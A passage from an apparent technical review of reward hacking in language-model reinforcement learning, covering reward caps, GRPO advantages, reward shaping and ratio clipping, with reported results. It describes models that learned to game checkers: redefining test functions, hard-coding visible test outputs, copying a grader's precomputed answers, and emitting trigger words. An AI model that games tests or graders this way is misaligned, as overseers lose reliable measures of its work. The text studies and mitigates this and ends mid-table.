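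In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, true values follow a standard Gaussian, and only responses with true values between −1 and 1 have errors. These errors are Gaussian with standard deviation 2, so their tails are light and they average zero at every level of quality. But nearly all the very high proxy rewards go to mediocre responses. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true value tends to 0 as filtering gets stricter. The calculation gives 1, the top of the affected range, but the conclusion is similar because the average still stops rising.

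Even a small, bounded error in the reward can do harm. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the reward as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious feature. Exponentiating the reward turns this sum into a product, so training multiplies a response's probability by one factor for its acceptability and another for the spurious feature. In the paper's two-point example, the reward looks predictive in the training data, yet training lowers the rate of acceptable outputs.

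### Measuring the tails of reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama 7B chat model. Pythia's rewards on random tokens and Starling's on the Llama texts were approximately Gaussian. The distribution of Starling's rewards on random tokens was ambiguous, with a tail heavier than a Gaussian's.

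They also searched for token sequences that would get extreme rewards from Starling. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, with a KL divergence of about 13. The exploit in the theorem, by contrast, gains a large reward with little KL divergence. But the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it could have missed ones with much higher rewards.

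These measurements describe the rewards, but the theorem about true value depends on the errors in them. Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed rewards strongly suggest light-tailed errors, because a heavy-tailed error could produce a light-tailed reward only if the true value had a heavy tail that cancelled it. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* adds that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a generalized Pareto distribution or check whether the fitted parameters were stable.

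Newer evidence on the tail's shape mostly agrees with that of Kwa and colleagues. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined 5,000 reward samples for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The bulk of each distribution was skewed, but its upper tail closely matched a truncated Gaussian. The tail indices in *Best-of-Tails* are not comparable with those of Kwa and colleagues, because they are calculated from the gaps between the rewards and the maximum reward of 1, and so describe how responses cluster near the top of the scale.

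Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also state that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They therefore created heavy tails by raising each reward's absolute value to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of the responses. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and used a stronger reward model as the judge. Under a KL penalty, the judge's scores rose at first and then collapsed, while the proxy reward generally kept rising.

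Since the ranking never changed, the size of the highest rewards must have contributed to the collapse, which supports limiting that size. Zhang, Li and colleagues changed the penalty instead of the reward. They used the Rényi divergence of order α, which punishes large increases in a response's probability more severely than the KL divergence does. The ideal policy then has

π(y) ∝ π0(y) · (r(y) − t)^(1/(α − 1)) for rewards above a threshold t, and π(y) = 0 below it

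For α = 2, the weight grows linearly above the threshold. For very large α, all responses above the threshold have nearly the same weight, as under a quantilizer. With α between 2 and 10, the judge's scores were much more stable and usually levelled off. But the Rényi divergence of a policy is never smaller than its KL divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues used the same penalty coefficient throughout, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty.

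### Wrong answers with widely spread scores

Researchers can directly measure the quality of the highest-scoring responses when a computer can check the answers. Gui and colleagues did this for 13 reward models on five tasks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. They compared the four highest-scoring of 32 responses to each prompt with the average.

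In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top responses were no worse than average. All six exceptions were on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. For three of these, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 responses was less accurate than choosing one at random, by 17.1 percentage points for InternLM2-7B, 16.5 for Starling-7B and 7.6 for Nemotron-340B. Starling belongs to the same family as the model whose rewards looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues, so a tail that looks light does not guarantee that the responses in it are good.

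Gui and colleagues then used half of the data for each combination to decide whether to limit N, and tested the limit on the other half. Compared with always using N = 32, accuracy rose by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations, where the top of the ranking was wrong, but by only 0.9 points over all 65, because the limit made little difference in the others.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain how this can happen without heavy tails. They used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. The highest score in a small sample therefore tends to belong to a correct answer, while in a large sample it may belong to a wrong one. If both sets of scores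 are Gaussian, the switch happens at roughly

N = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) )

Suppose correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. The formula gives N ≈ 260.

Exponential weights have a similar turning point. By the formula for the average of a lognormal weight, training multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by

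exp( −(difference in means)/β + (difference in variances)/(2β²) )

The first term favours correct answers and dominates when β is large. The second favours wrong answers and dominates when β is small. With the same numbers, if half of the base policy's answers are wrong and β = 0.2, the ideal targets are:

| Cap on the weight | Capped reward level r_C | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 97% |
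| 10^13 | 6 | 74% |
| 5 × 10^8 | 4 | 38% |
| 1,800 | 1.5 | 30% |
| 20 | 0.6 | 35% |
| So low that all weights are equal | below all rewards | 50% |

A cap helps here even though no distribution has a heavy tail. It works best when r_C is a little above the average score of correct answers, but a wide range of caps does nearly as well. Raising the temperature is a good alternative, since β = 0.69 without a cap gives 33 per cent wrong answers.

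The 97 per cent figure assumes unlimited samples. It comes from wrong answers about 6.5 standard deviations above their mean, which occur less than once in ten billion samples. No single batch would contain one, so limited sampling already gives some of the protection that a cap would. Repeated rounds weaken that protection because each round makes high-scoring wrong answers more common.

### A more accurate ranking at the top

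If much of the behaviour worth learning lies above r_C, a better reward would be more useful than a flatter one. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) makes this case with theory and experiments.

Their theory measures true quality by rank, so that it is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base policy. The proxy reward has the same uniform distribution but may order the responses differently. The KL divergence of the optimal policy then depends only on β, and its win rate against the base policy is

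∫ g(u) · exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du, with both integrals from 0 to 1

where g(u) is the true quality of the response with proxy reward u. An error at the top of the ranking counts exp(1/β) times as much as an equal error at the bottom, or about 22,000 times as much at β = 0.1. Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculate that a proxy which ranks only the best 10 per cent correctly soon approaches the best possible win rate as the policy moves away from the base. A proxy that reverses the order of the best responses looks fine at first, but the win rate later collapses.

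They do not consider a cap, but their formula can be extended to one. Suppose the proxy is correct for the worst 80 per cent of responses. The best 20 per cent can be in the right order, tied at the cap or in reverse order:

| Best 20% of responses | Win rate at a KL divergence of 1.6 | Win rate as β approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 93% | 100% |
| Tied at the cap | 90% | 90% |
| Reverse order | 85% | 80% |

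The cap does better than a misleading ranking but worse than an accurate one. The differences are modest because even the reversed proxy gives its highest score to a response of above-average quality. If the worst 1 per cent of responses are instead exploits that get the highest scores, the win rate without a cap falls almost to zero as β shrinks, while a cap that ties the top 10 per cent keeps it at about 86 per cent. Capping therefore helps most when the highest-scoring responses are terrible, and does the most harm when they are excellent and the proxy can tell them apart.

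Zhang, Wang and colleagues use rubrics, or lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria, to improve the ranking of top responses. A language model checks a response against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the response meets. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt, then compares two strong responses and adds or rewrites criteria to tell them apart. The iterative version repeats this step, each time using the two responses that score highest under the latest rubric.

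One of their medical prompts shows why this is necessary. Two good diagnoses of a dangerous blood clot near the brain both scored 18 out of 20 on the first rubric. GPT-4.1 then added several criteria, including one that required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. Weighted training on the original scores would have given both answers the same weight, as a cap does for answers above it.

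They used the rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, and GPT-4.1 compared the resulting answers with those from Qwen3-8B. The "good" and "great" responses below came from a weaker and a stronger Gemini model, and the diverse ones came from 16 models.

| Rubric | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Accuracy on strong responses | Accuracy on weaker responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
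| Written from the prompt only | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with 1 good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with 1 great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with 4 great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined with 4 great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The accuracy columns show how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two responses was better, with ties counted as errors. Refinement with great responses improved accuracy mainly among strong responses, where improvement is most useful according to the theory. The last row fits the theory less well, because its rubric had the best training results but was slightly less accurate among strong responses than the one above it.

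GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, which was meant to remove disagreements between writer and judge. Scores on HealthBench, which uses rubrics from experts, also rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

A cap on the reward does not prevent hacking when a model can reach the maximum without doing the task well. Rubric rewards can never exceed 1, yet models trained on the first rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly. Refining the rubrics delayed the decline until late in training but did not remove it. A cap also does not help against exploits that score no higher than honest solutions.

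Better examples of high-quality responses do not always produce a better reward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained a conventional reward model on health responses from the stronger Gemini model. It gave a win rate of 22.4 per cent, compared with 26.8 per cent for one trained on the base model's own responses. They suspect that a reward model trained this way learns superficial features of the stronger model's responses.

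In some tasks, the true reward is also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, whose profits depend heavily on a few huge gains and losses. If its rewards were capped, the agent would have no reason to prefer an enormous gain to a large one, so the cap itself would make the reward wrong.

### Fixed ceilings and moving ones

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of limiting rewards. The researchers trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a data set of preferences between responses. Their reward model agreed with held-out preferences about 70 per cent of the time. When rewards were not limited, the reward model's scores kept rising while the answers deteriorated into verbose or incoherent text. When a user asked for slides on chip design in aerospace,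 for instance, one model replied with a meaningless string of technical and celestial words.

Capping the reward at 5 substantially reduced this hacking over two passes through the data, with a lower final proxy reward and a higher final win rate. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect.

They then compared other transformations over one pass, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The table's length-controlled win rate compares each model with the one PPO started from, adjusting for answer length. MT-Bench tests conversation and is scored out of 10.

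| Reward used in PPO | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PPO (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Clipped to the mean ± 1 standard deviation | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Standardised by the mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Log-sigmoid, centred on a high reference reward | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
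| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Clipping was no better than leaving the reward alone, although it limits the reward on both sides. One possible reason is that the limits moved during training, because the pseudocode computes them from a running mean and standard deviation. If the average reward rose from 2 to 6 while the standard deviation stayed at 1, the ceiling would rise from 3 to 7. A model that learned to earn higher rewards by exploiting the reward model would therefore raise its own ceiling. The same thing happened with capped advantages in the four-answer example, where resetting the baseline each round let exploits take over.

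This explanation is an interpretation, since Fu and colleagues did not compare fixed and moving clips. It must also be incomplete, because min-max scaling worked well even though its range moves too, following a running minimum and maximum. One difference is that min-max scaling never gives a reward above 1, whereas clipping lets the average reward keep rising in its original units. The limit of 1 also makes the KL penalty larger relative to the reward. Clipping also has a floor, so all responses below it get the same reward, however bad they are.

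The best method, the centred sigmoid, is

shaped reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

where r_ref is the reward of a response from the starting model to the same prompt. The result always lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the probability that the reward model prefers the new response. Unlike a cap, it preserves the ranking of the best responses while shrinking the differences between them. A response 3 units better than the reference gets 0.953 and one 5 units better gets 0.993. Since r_ref comes from a model that does not change, the limit stays put. In a second pass through the data, the win rate declined under min-max scaling but stayed high with the sigmoid.

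Fu and colleagues also found that the reward model's preference scores tracked the judge's win rates up to about 0.8 and became unreliable above that. A score of 0.8 corresponds to a reward about 1.4 above the reference. Because a good cap r_C depends on where the reward's errors begin, this gives a rough estimate of where r_C should be for that reward model.

The benefit varied between models. With PPO on a second data set, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B collapsed under unshaped rewards but trained stably with the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B-Base showed no clear hacking with either reward. Fu and colleagues note that the sigmoid does little to raise the best win rate a model reaches during training. It mainly helps by keeping the win rate high for longer.

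A ceiling must also apply to the right quantity. In an earlier example, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) used a reward model that scores each step of a solution, and the language model learned to collect reward by repeating itself. The remedy limits the reward for each step so that most steps receive 0 and poor ones receive less than 0. Adding steps then does not increase the total reward. With a ceiling on the total instead, the language model could still have gained reward by repeating itself until it reached the ceiling.

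### From capped rewards in PPO to capped weights

These reward-shaping experiments all limit rewards in reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO, and none caps the weights in weighted likelihood training. The two methods have the same ideal target when they use the same reward, ceiling and β, so the PPO results are relevant, but there are three reasons they may not apply to weighted likelihood training.

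PPO trains a critic, a network that predicts future rewards, and very large rewards make its task harder. Fu and colleagues consider this an important source of the sigmoid's benefit. Many language-model versions of weighted training have no critic. The closest comparison is GRPO, which also lacks one, and its results were mixed. For Llama3.1-8B, the win rate with unshaped rewards fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 during training, while the sigmoid run ended near 0.62. For Qwen3-4B-Base, unshaped rewards finished slightly ahead, at about 0.84 against 0.81 for the sigmoid.

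The reward ceiling and the weight caps used in practice also differ greatly in size. With a KL coefficient β of 0.01, a reward ceiling of 5 corresponds to a weight cap of exp(500), or about 10^217. A weight cap of 20 at the same β corresponds to a reward ceiling of only 0.03. A cap of 20 matches a ceiling of 5 only when β is about 1.7, which makes training much gentler. The fixed ceiling's success is therefore weak evidence about the caps that practitioners use.

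Finally, PPO keeps sampling from the latest policy, so it can discover exploits that the base policy almost never produces. One round of weighted training cannot do this, so there might be less hacking for capping to prevent in a short run of weighted training than there was in PPO.

A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same samples with the same β but different caps, then have an independent judge measure both the exploits and the best honest work. Training would need to run for several rounds, with r_C fixed in some runs and following the average reward in others. No published study appears to have done this for weights of the form exp(r/β).

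## Rare solutions and rare exploits under pass or fail rewards

An exploit can be rare without earning an extreme reward. In many programming tasks, the reward records only whether a program passes its tests, so a program that tampers with the tests earns as much as one that solves the problem. Genuine solutions and exploits then have the same weight exp(r/β) at every temperature β, and no cap on that weight can separate them. A cap can help when rewards are graded and the highest scores go to errors.

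Suppose 10 per cent of the base policy's programs pass honestly, 0.1 per cent pass through an exploit and the rest fail. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.2, every pass has a weight of exp(5), about 148, and every failure has a weight of 1. The exact target contains 93.4 per cent honest solutions and 0.93 per cent exploits. Capping the weights at 20 lowers these shares to 68.5 and 0.69 per cent. Honest solutions outnumber exploits by 100 to 1 before and after training, with or without the cap. If exploits started at 10 per cent and honest solutions at 0.1 per cent, exploits would outnumber honest solutions by the same ratio throughout.

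With only two reward levels, capping the weights has the same effect as raising the temperature. A cap of 20 gives weights of 1 and 20, the same as using β = 1/log 20 (about 0.33) without a cap.

### How group normalisation brings rarity back

Rarity does affect the size of an update in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of imperfect reward checkers, credit DeepSeek-R1 with popularising its use with pass-or-fail rewards. GRPO draws G responses to a prompt and standardises their rewards:

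advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a share p of the group passes, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The advantages are therefore

pass: √((1 − p)/p)  and  failure: −√(p/(1 − p))

Mroueh (2025) derived these weights in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and showed that GRPO raises the probability of success above the reference policy's. Gupta and Joshi point out that the result holds for any pass-or-fail reward, so "success" includes any exploit that passes.

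When only one of G responses passes, p = 1/G and that response's advantage is √(G − 1), which is about 3.9 for G = 16 and 7.9 for G = 64. As *SPPO* (2026) notes, some programs divide by G − 1 instead of G when they compute the standard deviation. The advantages are then 3.75 and 7.88.

| Passes among 16 responses | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Total push towards passes |
|---|---|---|---|
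| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 |

The last column is the sum of the passes' advantages divided by 16, which equals √(p(1 − p)), as *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows. A lone pass gets almost four times the weight of a pass in an evenly split group, but its group's total push towards passing is only about half as large.

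The bottom row shows the opposite case, where failures are rare. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes how failures become fewer and their negative advantages grow larger as accuracy improves. A cap on positive advantages limits only rare passes, while a cap on both positive and negative advantages also limits rare failures.

The same thing would happen in weighted likelihood training if the exponent contained standardised advantages. At β = 1, a lone pass would have a weight of exp(3.87), about 48, in a group of 16 and about 2,800 in a group of 64. A cap of 20 would lower the weight of a lone pass in a group of 16, and of every pass in a group of 64 with six or fewer passes.

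### Where a cap on advantages binds

A passing response's advantage depends on how rare passes of any kind are, whether solutions or exploits, because the formula contains only the total share of passes. Suppose there are four prompts, with groups of 16 responses and advantages capped at 2. The cap takes effect when three or fewer responses in a group pass.

| Honest passes | Exploits | Typical advantage of a pass | Effect of the cap |
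|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | about 1 | almost none |
| 1% | 50% | about 1 | almost none |
| 1% | 0.1% | 3.9 | halves it; 10 in 11 passes are honest |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3.9 | halves it; 10 in 11 passes are exploits |

In the top row, honest solutions are common and exploits are rare. About one group in seven contains an exploit, usually alongside about eight honest solutions, so the exploit gets an advantage of about 1. The row below reverses the rates, so a rare honest solution gets the same modest advantage as the exploits around it, and the cap does not help in either case.

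In the bottom two rows, very few responses pass. About 84 per cent of groups contain no pass and give no training signal, and most of the others contain exactly one. The cap halves the influence of that one response, whether it is an honest solution or an exploit. It therefore slows the learning of honest solutions on some hard prompts and of exploits on others. Which effect is larger depends on which kind of pass is more common where passes are rare.

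### Lucky guesses

Guessing correctly is a milder way to pass without doing the intended work. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, observe that a model choosing at random on a four-option question passes a quarter of the time, and that a single lucky pass among 16 attempts gets the same advantage, 3.87, as a single pass reached by reasoning. Answers to free-form mathematics problems can also be guessed. In a training set of about 7,500 problems, 56 per cent had short answers from a limited range, and a model that always answered "2" would score 2.69 per cent.

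SignBalance gives every pass the same advantage, c, however rare passes are. Each failure gets −c times the number of passes divided by the number of failures, so the advantages sum to zero. This resembles a very strict cap, with the failures' advantages rescaled to match.

SignBalance raised the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 65.6 to 71.9 per cent on SAT mathematics questions and from 29.5 to 35.4 per cent on AQuA, another multiple-choice test. The SAT gain may amount to only four questions, since all the reported SAT scores are multiples of 1/64. On MATH-500, where most answers are hard to guess, accuracy fell from 56.6 to 53.6 per cent. This drop would be expected if flattening the advantages also weakens rare but genuine solutions. A 3-billion-parameter model showed no such drop, scoring 64.8 per cent with SignBalance and 64.0 per cent with GRPO.

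Rescaling the failures also mattered. When Wang and colleagues gave every pass +c and every failure −c, accuracy on MATH-500 fell further, to 51.8 per cent. A cap that shrinks a rare pass's advantage but leaves the failures' advantages unchanged would also unbalance the group, though in a different way.

### When wrong answers gain probability

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how GRPO behaves when a checker makes random mistakes. Their result depends on one number:

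J = (share of correct answers that pass) − (share of wrong answers that pass)

If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. Let b be the probability of a wrong answer. In the simplest version of their model, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, b changes at the rate

db/dt = −η · (J/σ) · b² · (1 − b)²

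where η is the learning rate. Wrong answers lose probability when J is positive and gain it when J is negative. At J = 0 the training has no preferred direction.

The experiment used 10,239 Python problems and Qwen2.5-3B, which solved about 12.8 per cent of the validation problems before training. Each setting had five training runs of 1,410 steps, with test results flipped at random.

| Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | J | Accuracy after training |
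|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction in every row. The model also predicts that noise with positive J only delays learning and leaves the final accuracy unchanged, but 1,410 steps are too few to confirm that. Other experiments are evidence against this second prediction as a general rule. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in one study when 30 per cent of the questions had flipped rewards, which corresponds to J = 0.4.

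Clipping the policy ratio does not change this equation to leading order. The ratio equals 1 before the update and stays within roughly η of 1 after a small step. If the clipping range extends to 1.2 and a step moves the ratio to 1.01, clipping has no effect. Rad and colleagues show that the ratio correction changes the average update only by terms of order η², and that clipping is inactive for small enough steps. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes the limiting case in which the old and new probabilities are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping does not change the gradient. This argument does not cover large steps or repeated updates on the same batch.

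A cap on the advantage takes effect even at the smallest step size. The advantage multiplies the gradient directly, so reducing it from 3.9 to 2 roughly halves a lone pass's contribution.

### Exploits are not random errors

Random errors are equally likely on every wrong answer, so a model can't learn to cause them, but it can learn an exploit that passes reliably. Suppose 90 per cent of correct programs pass and 1 per cent of wrong ones do, and the wrong programs that pass all use one exploit, which always works. J is 0.89, which looks excellent, yet the exploit gets a higher average reward than a correct program.

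In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such errors into a checker for sums of decimal numbers. In some runs, the checker passed any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still mostly did the arithmetic correctly. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code it could not run, followed by an invented output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3 per cent for "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent for "python", against 85.6 per cent with an error-free checker. A trigger word that worked only half the time did not come to dominate the model's responses.

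Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when very few wrong answers passed at the start. The damage depended on how often the trigger initially appeared, how large an advantage it brought, and whether the accompanying behaviour interfered with the task.

The equations of Rad and colleagues also predict how passing answers compete. They group responses into distinct ways of answering, each with its own adjustable score. When J is positive, the correct approach that is most common at the start eventually displaces the other correct ones, because the policy samples it more often and so reinforces it more often. An exploit that always passes is equivalent to a correct approach in these equations, so whichever of honest solutions and exploits starts out more common should displace the other. A cap on advantages reduces both by the same factor, which slows the displacement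 without changing its outcome. Exact weighted likelihood training instead preserves the original ratio between them.

The prediction assumes that training on one prompt doesn't affect the model's behaviour on others, but an exploit learned on one prompt can spread to hundreds of others that each need a different honest solution.

### Two loopholes and 325 training runs

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied this in real training, recording 325 GRPO runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site. Each environment had one of two loopholes. In most runs the model could define its own version of the function that ran the tests. In 20 runs the prompt showed example tests, and the model could print the expected outputs without solving the problem.

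A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or the loophole's weaker check, so an exploit could earn the same 3.5 as a correct solution. Deng and colleagues defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses hacked. Their count includes some programs that solved the problem but also supplied an overly lenient test function, so a hacking rate of 50 per cent does not mean that half the programs were wrong.

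The initial hacking rate did not determine when hacking reached 50 per cent. Some policies that hacked more often at the start took substantially longer to reach that level, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different times. In the environment with visible examples, programs that passed only those examples were more often flawed attempts than clear cases of hard-coding, yet hard-coding eventually dominated. Initial counts of behaviours are evidently not enough to apply the rule that the most common passing behaviour comes to dominate.

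Drawing more responses per prompt could bring the onset forward. Deng and colleagues' explanation is that a larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the relevant formula: if each response passes with probability p, a group contains both passes and failures with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

which is about G · p when passes are rare. At p = 1 per cent, this is 15 per cent for groups of 16 and 47 per cent for groups of 64.

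Normalisation adds a second cause. A lone exploit has an advantage of 7.9 in a group of 64, compared with 3.9 in a group of 16. Multiplying the chance of a lone pass by its advantage and dividing by the group size G gives an average push of about p · √(G − 1) when G · p is small. Quadrupling the group therefore roughly doubles the push towards a very rare exploit. With advantages capped at 2, the average push would be about 2p for both group sizes. The same arithmetic applies to rare honest solutions.

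Training on easy problems first also led to an earlier onset than many other prompt orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the exploits the model has found. The advantage formula is consistent with this explanation, because an exploit on a hard problem is often the only pass in its group.

They also built a simulator that learns from a few runs how reinforcing a behaviour on one prompt affects the others. It predicted the median onset of hacking in new training settings with an average error of 11.3 per cent. Four prompt orders that they designed and chose with its help delayed the onset by an average of 96.6 per cent compared with four ordinary orders, and accuracy before the onset was slightly higher. Changing the prompt order can evidently delay hacking considerably without changing the reward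 or the weights.

The 325 runs varied the model size, the choice and order of prompts, the number of responses, the learning rate and the KL penalty. They did not vary caps on weights or advantages, so they provide no direct evidence about truncation. A useful test would be to repeat the runs with 16 and 64 responses under the same cap on advantages. If hacking still began earlier with 64 responses, this would be due more to finding exploits than to larger advantages.

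### Models with and without heavy reinforcement learning

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares finished models instead of training runs. It gives a model a long task, such as cleaning data or searching server logs, with tools and the opportunity to cheat. In one log task, a model found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them.

The most useful comparison among the 13 models is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining data. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly by supervised fine-tuning, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6 per cent of cases (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent (10.0 to 18.5). The gap was between 11 and 16 percentage points in each of the four task families.

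Thaman calls the comparison observational, because all of the later training differed between the two models. It can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, let alone the effects of particular components such as group normalisation, pass-or-fail rewards or the lack of a cap.

Thaman also tested harder versions of the tasks, which offered the same opportunities to cheat but needed more honest work, a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, for example from 0.6 to 3.9 per cent for V3 and from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent for R1-Zero. If the same happens during training, exploits will be most common on the hard prompts, where lone passes get their largest advantages and a cap would bind. That is a point in favour of a cap, but the case for one depends on the share of passes that are exploits, and the benchmark reports exploits as a share of all attempts.

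Better checking addresses the problem more directly. When Thaman protected the grading files and checked each step more strictly, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. Unlike a cap, a check that makes an exploit fail during training gives it a lower reward than an honest solution.

### Favouring hard prompts with a bounded weight

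A training method can emphasise hard prompts without creating extreme weights. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on expert solutions and multiplies each solution's log-likelihood by 1 − p, where p is the model's own success rate on that problem. This weight is the advantage of a correct solution, which is its reward of 1 minus the model's average reward of p.

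The weight 1 − p never exceeds 1, so it needs no cap. As p falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, this weight rises from 0.5 to 0.99, while GRPO's weight, √((1 − p)/p), rises from 1 to 9.9.

Wen and colleagues estimate p from only two sampled responses, so the weight is always 0, 0.5 or 1. The weight equals 1 − p on average, but a problem the model solves half the time gets a weight of 0 in a quarter of cases. On MATH-500, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 56.4 per cent before training, 52.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on the expert solutions and 57.4 after weighted fine-tuning. GRPO reached 59.4 with eight responses per problem. The weights therefore mostly prevented the harm from ordinary fine-tuning. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the weights made no difference on this test, and GRPO scored far higher.

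The weights on a model's own samples can be bounded in the same way. Dr. GRPO, one of the variants in Gupta and Joshi's review, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so each pass has an advantage of 1 − p. A lone pass among 16 samples then gets 0.94, less than twice the 0.5 that a pass gets in an evenly split group. This limits the influence of a lone exploit and a lone honest solution equally.

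Weighted training on expert solutions never reinforces the sampled responses, so an exploit among them can't spread that way. But an exploit that passes still raises the estimate of p, which lowers the expert solution's weight. If a model passed a problem 90 per cent of the time by cheating, the expert solution would have an average weight of only 0.1, and training would do little to teach the model to solve the problem honestly.

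## Clipping the policy ratio, a different operation with different effects

Clipping the policy ratio limits how far training on one batch of samples moves the model, whatever the rewards were, while capping a reward weight limits how much a high reward counts. Evidence about one operation rarely applies to the other.

### Three rules and their gradients

Let ρ be the policy ratio of a sampled token and A its advantage. In each of the methods below, the token changes the model's parameters in proportion to

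weight × A × ∇ log π

where ∇ log π is the direction that makes the token more likely. Without any limit, the weight is ρ itself.

PPO and GRPO maximise the smaller of ρ · A and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A. The clip function moves a number outside the range to the nearer end, and ε is often 0.2. Once ρ has left the range in the direction that A favours, the smaller term is constant, so its gradient is zero:

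weight = 0 if A > 0 and ρ > 1 + ε, or if A < 0 and ρ < 1 − ε; otherwise weight = ρ

Truncated importance sampling uses

weight = min(ρ, C)

where C is a cap on the ratio. The software treats this weight as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, so a token above the cap still affects training.

CISPO (clipped importance sampling policy optimisation) comes from *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a large reasoning model. Its rule is

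weight = clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)

The MiniMax team set no lower limit, so in its experiments CISPO was the same as truncated importance sampling applied to each token. The table below compares PPO at ε = 0.2 with a cap of 1.2.

| Advantage | Ratio ρ | Weight in PPO or GRPO | Weight with the ratio capped at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Positive | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
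| Positive | 3 | 0 | 1.2 |
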